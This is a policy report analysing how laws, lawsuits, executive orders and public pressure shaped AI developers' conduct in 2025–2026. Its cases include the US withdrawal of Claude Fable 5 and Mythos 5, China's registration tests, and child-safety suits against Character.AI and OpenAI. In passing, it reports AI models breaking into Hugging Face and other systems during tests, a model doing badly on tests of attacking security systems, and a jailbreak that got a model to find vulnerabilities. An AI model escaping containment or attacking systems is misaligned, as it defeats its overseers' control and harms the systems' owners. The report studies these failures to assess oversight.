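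These older laws regulate conduct, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the company. But enforcing them is slow, and a court has to decide what "adequate" monitoring means after the damage is done. Transparency laws may help because they require developers to publish frameworks and system cards, which prosecutors can compare with the facts. The suit could also reveal internal messages and schedules that would show why OpenAI acted as it did last summer. OpenAI had already tightened its monitoring by the time Bonta sued, so the suit itself didn't cause that change.

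The EU's AI Office gained the power to compel developers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

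The office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission has held with developers since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks. The AI Act may have changed conduct most through these dialogues, because an official who asks why a test is missing can get it added without a fine. But the dialogues are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they work. The enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web. That is enough to question a few developers closely, but probably not dozens.

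### China's registration rules

China controls release more tightly than any of these jurisdictions, though mainly for other reasons. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices and had registered 346 services by March 2025. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after officials had approved it.

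A technical standard from 2024 sets pass marks for the assessment:

- The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- It needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of them.
- It needs at least 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

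The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. No American state sets a pass mark. A developer can't meet the Chinese standard just by describing its intentions, because officials can ask the model the test questions themselves.

The rules seem to change how models behave. In its September 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. CAISI isn't neutral, but one would expect censorship, since the first group of risks on the list is content that offends "core socialist values". The other groups are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

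None of these groups directly covers biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. That is consistent with how easily jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's R1 in the same tests. The registered app may have filters that the version CAISI tested lacks, but anyone can download that version. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. If a Chinese developer's models had broken out of an internal test, as OpenAI's did, the registration system would not have covered the test. A framework that Chinese standards officials updated in 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and carries no penalty.

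China's example suggests that law can change conduct as well as documents when officials have a definite standard, test products against it themselves and can keep a product off the market. Such a standard is easier to write for forbidden political statements than for a risk that experts can't yet measure.

### How companies change the laws

Companies influence laws before they take effect. California's first attempt at a binding law, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, keep a way to shut a model down, and judge whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom said a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public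 a false sense of security.

Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, later introduced SB 53. The July 2025 version still required annual audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the law Newsom signed that September did not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after the industry lobbied them.

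Wiener now says that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is defending his own bill, but the lack of mandatory audits affected what the public learned. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. The company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June, though it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

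New York also weakened its bill before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators had agreed to bring it close to California's law. The agreement removed the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million.

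The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It chose Alex Bores, who wrote New York's bill, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta committed a reported $65 million to its own groups, mainly for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Mission Local reported that Wiener, who is also running for Congress, has received hundreds of thousands of dollars from Anthropic and OpenAI employees. The companies and their staff don't all want the same laws, but the opponents of regulation have had far more money.

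Spending has had less effect in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta and 35 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, and the final bill left the ban out. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

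Lawsuits have been more effective. Colorado had passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued, and in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the law. In May Colorado replaced it with a much narrower version, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). A state with a small legal budget may give up a law it could have defended.

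The fight over SB 53 suggests that companies saw it as more than paperwork, but they fought hardest against audits, liability and bans on release, which the final law left out. They accepted the requirements to publish frameworks, which were the least likely to change their conduct because most of them already had frameworks.

Illinois broke that pattern in July 2026 by requiring annual audits. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have preferred to help write a stricter law that was coming anyway. Wiener and Bores, two of the legislators who had done most to replace voluntary commitments with law, did not wait for a stricter one. On 4 September, they and an Illinois colleague called on the leading developers to agree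 on a voluntary industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

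## Do direct government orders make models safer?

A direct government order is the fastest way to act on a model already in use, because it needs no new law and no agreement from the company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models about a day after officials heard of a fault in one of them. By contrast, California's attorney general sued OpenAI four months after its models broke into Hugging Face.

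Supporters of direct government orders argue that a dangerous model can cause harm before legislators finish drafting a bill. Critics answer that acting quickly does little good if officials rely on weak evidence or have goals other than safety. American officials gave AI companies several orders and pointed requests in 2026, and not all of them were meant to make models more cautious.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

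On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with strong classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI in cyber defence. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

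On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The table covers the next 24 hours, in Washington time. It draws on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and on the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which Anthropic published that Friday.

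| When | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon calls officials. At least five other companies call that evening or the next morning | Sources who spoke to Axios |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success | An administration official |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details | A source at Anthropic |
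| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter putting both models under export controls | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Export controls require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or share it with foreigners. The letter barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

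The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. Both accounts could be true if the morning calls concerned a jailbreak that Amodei thought minor, and if officials described it as a threat only at one o'clock. Neither side denies that Anthropic kept the model running until the letter came.

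Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of American organizations that, according to MeriTalk, operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

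Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them. It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It also offered computing power for government tests.

Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited commitments from Anthropic in the letter that lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

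That last condition makes these promises much stronger than those companies gave the White House in 2023, because Anthropic could suddenly lose its best product if it broke them. But "circumstances" can mean almost anything, so Anthropic also has a reason to please officials on matters unrelated to safety.

### Was the fault dangerous?

Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. She said that the researchers had asked what defenders ordinarily ask, and that defenders can't keep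 up with attackers unless AI models answer such questions.

Less of the officials' case is public. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the fault as an isolated one. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That suspicion would explain why the government acted quickly and why it chose export controls. But Semafor could not learn the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

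Anthropic gave Moussouris the report, and it had strong reason to play the fault down. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, stood to lose money by raising the alarm, which makes its concern more credible. Nobody could be sure that Friday morning how much more the technique might unlock, so a pause of a few days was a defensible precaution.

Keeping the product off the market for 18 days is harder to defend. According to Anthropic's summary, CAISI judged the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own experts found little wrong with the product the department had taken off the market. CAISI has not published its results.

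### What became safer

The benefit of blocking a technique depends on what attackers can do without it. Suppose 1,000 attackers would have used the jailbreak and the new classifier stops 990 of them. If only 100 of those 990 needed Fable 5, the classifier has prevented at most 100 attacks, because the rest can get the same answers from another model. Anthropic's tests suggest the real number is close to zero. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that was among those that could find the same vulnerabilities.

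Ordinary users did notice the new classifier, which Anthropic admits flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The repair meets the tests for crediting the government's order, because it came quickly, for a stated reason, and at the one company under orders. But it probably made very little difference to anyone's safety.

The order may have had more effect on how Anthropic behaved afterwards. The company set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and a program for outside researchers to submit them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it.

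By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two questions. It might score high on the third, because Anthropic told officials that the technique was relatively simple. The June proposal did not include a method for combining the scores, and the outcome of a dispute like this one would depend on that method. Still, a shared scale would at least let officials and companies argue about the same thing, which they did not do on 12 June.

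Some of the promises were less new than they looked. Anthropic had already been letting the government test its models before release for nearly two years, and says it had spent the previous ten weeks working with officials on their new approach. The clearest sign of a lasting change came in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organizations and said it was coordinating with the government on access for others. This is what we would expect if it had agreed to settle its release plans with officials first.

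The order also missed the danger posed by the models' own behavior. Officials were worried about customers misusing the model, but about a month later it came to light that Claude models had carried out break-ins during tests. A better classifier could not have prevented these break-ins, because they were failures in how the models behaved and how testers contained them.

### GPT-5.6 and the effect on other companies

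The best argument for the June order is that it scared other developers into being more careful. "Companies will not screw with the White House," said one person, who told Axios that the result was effectively a licensing regime. An administration official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

Later in June, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, though Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

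CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In July the company announced a public launch after a source said that the administration had given it a green light. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

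The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that said no, which made a request harder to refuse. How much the June order influenced OpenAI is uncertain, because the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to Axios' source. An internal launch plan from early June would show whether OpenAI had intended a wider release.

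It is also unclear what the delay achieved, because neither CAISI nor OpenAI has said whether the extra tests found anything. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that went on sale, later did badly in OpenAI's own tests of whether it would attack security systems, so the officials' clearance did not guarantee that the model would stay within its instructions. The officials seem to have been checking only whether hackers could misuse it.

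Control over releases also doesn't cover models that a company keeps internal. One such model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in the same month that GPT-5.6 went on sale.

### What the order cost defenders and allies

More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the withdrawal because it hindered their defensive work, Baran reported. The loss of Mythos 5 is especially hard to justify because Amazon had found the jailbreak in Fable 5, the public version, and the users of Mythos 5 were partners Anthropic had chosen because they fix vulnerabilities. Even the American partners lost the model for two weeks. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

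Allied governments also lost out. Many had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, Just Security noted. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that if someone else controls your infrastructure, they can unplug it.

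Just Security also pointed out that the government had contradicted the presidential memorandum of a week earlier, which was meant to stop companies from disabling AI that American security agencies depend on. The government made Anthropic disable AI that America's allies depend on. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it baffling that officials would cut off allies while loosening controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

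These harms can also reduce safety. If European governments respond by funding their own models, there will be more frontier developers, some beyond the reach of American orders. Companies may also become less open. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from telling the government about their models. Researchers who find a fault in a competitor's or partner's product now know that reporting it to Washington may get the product taken off the market.

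Anthropic argued that applying the same standard everywhere would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought a general rule would make frontier models unprofitable to build, and perhaps illegal, because so many of the people who build them are foreign. Some campaigners for a pause might welcome that. Officials did not apply the standard generally, however. About two weeks later they treated GPT-5.6 more leniently, which helped the industry but made it harder to tell what the standard was.

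### The executive order and its secret framework

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. An earlier, unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Officials had argued for weeks over how strict and how mandatory the programme should be.

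The order's wording is narrower than the White House later suggested when it cited the order as proof that companies need no permission. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence for Fable 5. Companies therefore have a promise that officials won't base a licensing system on this order, but no protection from one with a different legal basis.

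The agencies finished the framework on time. The White House met with companies about it in early August, but a White House official would not give CBS News any details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right wrote to ask for its publication. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller developers and those who release their models openly.

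Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. It also asked which companies counted as trusted partners and what legal authority the framework rested on. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one of the records is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

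Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the government published its tests of hacking ability, developers could train their models to pass them, and foreign hackers could learn what American agencies fear most. These risks are a reason to black out a threshold or a test question, but a poor reason to hide the legal basis for the arrangement or what a company agrees to when it joins.

The secrecy also weakens the framework as a safety measure. A start-up can't prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen. Outsiders can't check whether officials hold two companies to the same standard, which is a reasonable concern given that they treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 differently.

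### Keeping models from British testers

In September a request from US officials reduced outside testing. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, Politico reported on the 24th. A senior official said the reason was "Because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

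The American position makes some sense. A model that can find unknown flaws in government networks endangers anyone who has not yet patched them, and the United States wants to patch first. If its agencies worked quickly, the British would lose only a few days.

But UK AISI is one of the few bodies able to test such models properly. It had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before that model's release. Four days after Politico's story, it published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. A policy that delays such tests makes models more likely to go on sale before anyone independent has found their faults.

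The administration dropped the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, the president's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a stricter position than Trump had taken before. Officials changed both positions without a new law or published rule, and could change them again just as easily.

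### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in the year, the government had pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

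Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later his officials ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

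Hegseth had used two different laws for the designation, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results have differed:

- On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked both Trump's ban and the order to contractors.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

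On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court was likely to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The Pentagon has a serious argument. Hegseth worried, as did the majority, that a model with too many restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation. Many people would also rather have an elected government decide how the military uses a weapon than leave it to the company that sells it. The Pentagon could have addressed both concerns by buying from another company. Instead, the designation punished Anthropic for the terms it had offered. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business.

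The pressure did not make Anthropic drop either prohibition. The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Only a company with plenty of other customers could afford to refuse, and some of the people who left ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's Pentagon contract moved to Anthropic.

The Pentagon had more success with Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI announced its contract the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The following week it added a term on domestic surveillance that resembles one of Anthropic's limits, but outsiders can't tell how firmly the term binds the Pentagon. Google no longer had such a limit, having dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier. An order can therefore weaken safety limits across the industry even when its target refuses, because the government moves to suppliers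 that demand fewer restrictions.

### Whose aims an order serves

In February the government told Anthropic that its limits were too strict, and in June that its safeguards were too weak. Both demands make sense if the aim was national security as the administration understood it, with powerful models fully available to the American military and out of reach of foreigners. The September request, which kept new models from a friendly foreign government, also fits that aim. The February and June demands look contradictory if the aim was safety in general.

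National security and public safety overlap when the danger is a foreign hacker with a powerful tool. They differ when the danger is how the military uses a model, when an ally's hospital needs the model, or when the model misbehaves during a test. Such misbehavior was the most serious problem of the summer, and it prompted no publicly known direct order.

A less generous explanation is that officials wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Sacks denied that the June order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. The request to OpenAI soon afterwards supports his denial, because a source said officials made it because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. But OpenAI got a private request and time to prepare, while Anthropic got an ultimatum over a model that officials had known was coming. Lin's finding of retaliation concerns only the earlier dispute, and the appeals court disagreed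 about the part of that dispute it heard, but the finding makes it harder to trust officials' motives for the June order.

On the night it lost Fable 5, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The letter it had received that afternoon gave no specific reason. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons for a final emergency order. Written reasons would have shown whether officials were acting on Amazon's report, which Anthropic could answer, or on the suspicion about China, which Anthropic says officials never raised with it.

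## Do the levers work alone or only together?

The US government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 after Amazon reported a fault, though customers had not protested and no court had ruled. People who think one strong lever is enough can point to cases like this, in which an official with the right legal power acted without public pressure. Others think such cases are rare. They argue that companies ignore researchers who lack public support, that public anger fades unless someone turns it into a specific demand, and that officials seldom use their powers without both evidence and pressure.

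Levers that fail alone can work together, partly because their costs to a developer add up. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million. Without it, the developer would lose $20 million from angry customers and face a $100 million lawsuit with a 15 per cent chance of success, which is an expected cost of $15 million. Neither threat is enough alone, but together they come to $35 million, so the developer adds the safeguard. If a researcher then publishes tests that raise the plaintiffs' chances to 40 per cent, the lawsuit's expected cost rises to $40 million, which is enough without the customers. The same tests would add nothing to the legal threat if no law allowed anyone to sue.

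### Children and chatbots

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to invented characters. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with one of them, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The table lists the main outside pressure on Character.AI and OpenAI alongside what each company did.

| When | Outside pressure | What the companies did |
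|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI (22nd) | Character.AI announces pop-ups with a suicide helpline and stricter filters for minors the same day |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and parental controls |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children (25th). The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI (26th) | OpenAI says on the 26th that it will add parental controls |
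| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to answer questions about chatbots and children (11th). Bereaved parents testify in the Senate (16th) | OpenAI announces age prediction (16th) and launches parental controls (29th) |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots (13th). Two senators propose banning them for minors (28th) | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s (29th) |
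| January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI | Character.AI agrees to settle with several families. OpenAI begins using age prediction |

Researchers had already shown a problem. On 6 August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, published *Fake Friend*. The group had repeatedly asked ChatGPT 60 questions about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53 per cent of 1,200 answers harmful. OpenAI did not announce parental controls until the Raine family sued 20 days later.

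The Raines' lawsuit combined all three levers. It included their son's conversations with ChatGPT, made news around the world, and sought a court order requiring age checks and parental controls. OpenAI would probably have added some protection anyway. On 4 August it had announced reminders to take breaks and said it was working on better responses to users in distress, and California's legislators were already working on their bill. But without the lawsuit, OpenAI probably wouldn't have promised parental controls that day.

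Character.AI's decision to exclude minors from open-ended chat is harder to credit to a single lever. California's law required operators to have a plan for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine, and it let injured users sue, but it did not require companies to exclude minors. The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. It did not mention the families suing it, though a defendant has good reason to leave that out. By its own count, under-18s were less than a tenth of its users, so it could do without them, but it had still kept them for a year after Garcia sued.

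### Whether the protections work

The evidence is thin and mostly concerns how easily children can avoid the new controls. In October 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post got around ChatGPT's parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening another account. Age prediction is meant to catch such users by estimating their age from how they use ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one stage misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults.

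Some evidence suggests that the answers themselves have improved. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in its own tests, an updated model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of difficult conversations about self-harm, up from 77 per cent. A 9 per cent failure rate is still high for this subject. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce conversations from 2025 described in a newly unredacted complaint by Kentucky, but could not. One reporter's attempt can't establish that the problem is gone, but it is consistent with Character.ai's claim to have added safeguards.

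No published study shows that fewer children come to harm. Teenagers whom Character.AI turned away could have moved to another chatbot. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that British children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both groups use them for companionship.

### What the lawsuits have achieved

The families have changed products without winning a trial. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found no other substantive ruling in the cases he could read, and no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The Character.AI settlements ended in dismissals that month. A settlement compensates a family, but it doesn't clarify the law and often keeps the company's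 internal documents from the public.

OpenAI now faces far more claims. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs in four private suits filed the same day, says one is over the death of a 15-year-old. The group had already filed a dozen other suits, and California's courts are handling many of them together.

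Supporters of liability hope that this will do to AI companies what earlier litigation did to cigarette makers, a comparison in the title of Stan (2026), *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Much depends on how much the defendant owns. Let p be the chance that a product causes serious harm, s the chance that a court then makes the company pay, D the damage, and A the company's assets. Its expected cost is

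p × s × (the smaller of D and A)

Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of causing $500 million in damage and, if it does, an even chance of having to pay for it. A rich company's expected loss is $25 million, so it should buy a $10 million safeguard that prevents the harm. A company worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $2.5 million and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

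Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions serious revenue trouble as well as the lawsuits, so the families' suits may have contributed little to the bankruptcy. Bankruptcy usually halts private suits against a company while a court sorts out its debts. People harmed later may find no money left, and the threat of a lawsuit will do little to restrain a start-up in similar financial trouble.

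### OpenAI's restructuring

The dispute over who would control OpenAI involved no injured users. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and from 2019 the charity controlled a business that limited investors' profits. In September 2024 the press reported that OpenAI wanted to end the charity's control, and on 27 December OpenAI published a plan to do so. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a company that balances its owners' profits against a stated public purpose. The charity would hold shares and spend its money on health, education and science.

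Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran its competitor xAI, asked a federal court to block the plan. In February 2025 he also led a $97.4 billion bid for the charity's assets. More than 50 nonprofit and labour groups opposed the plan in a petition to California's attorney general on 9 April. Two weeks later former employees, law professors and AI researchers published *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It argued that the charity held control of OpenAI for the public, and that no price could make up for losing that control.

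On 5 May OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The deal closed on 28 October, after both attorneys general had agreed not to oppose it.

| | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The business runs itself, with the charity as a shareholder | The charity appoints the business's directors and can remove them |
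| Charity's stake | Shares, with no amount given | About 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion, with the right to more if the company's value rises enough |
| Decisions about safety | Directors balance profit and public purpose | Directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns |
| Stopping a release | No such power described | A committee of the charity's board can require safeguards or stop a release |
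| Cap on investors' profits | Removed | Removed |

The attorneys general had the decisive power. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation based in California, and in both states the attorney general can sue to stop a charity from giving away its assets. They could also wait longer than OpenAI, because SoftBank, the company's largest new investor, could cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion to as little as $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of 2025.

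The attorneys general would probably have demanded something even without the campaigners, since Delaware's had begun asking questions in 2024. But they might well have settled for a fair price, the usual issue when a charity sells a business. Instead, the May announcement met the open letter's central demand less than two weeks after the letter appeared. The timing could be a coincidence, because private talks with officials had been going on for months. The broader coalition, which wanted the charity's assets moved to independent organizations, got less of what it wanted.

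Musk's part is harder to assess. The judge refused in March to freeze the restructuring, which closed while his lawsuit was still pending. His bid put a public price on the charity's assets, which made it awkward for OpenAI to offer less. But because he owns a competitor, he also gave OpenAI an easy way to dismiss its critics, so it helped the other campaigners that officials heard the same arguments from people with no commercial interest.

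The dispute also became entangled with the one over children. On 5 September 2025, ten days after the Raine family sued, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the deaths were unacceptable and reminded it that they were reviewing its restructuring. OpenAI had already said on 2 September that it would launch parental controls within a month, so their launch on the 29th is weak evidence that the letter had an effect. The letter more plausibly influenced the final terms, in which OpenAI promised California to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers.

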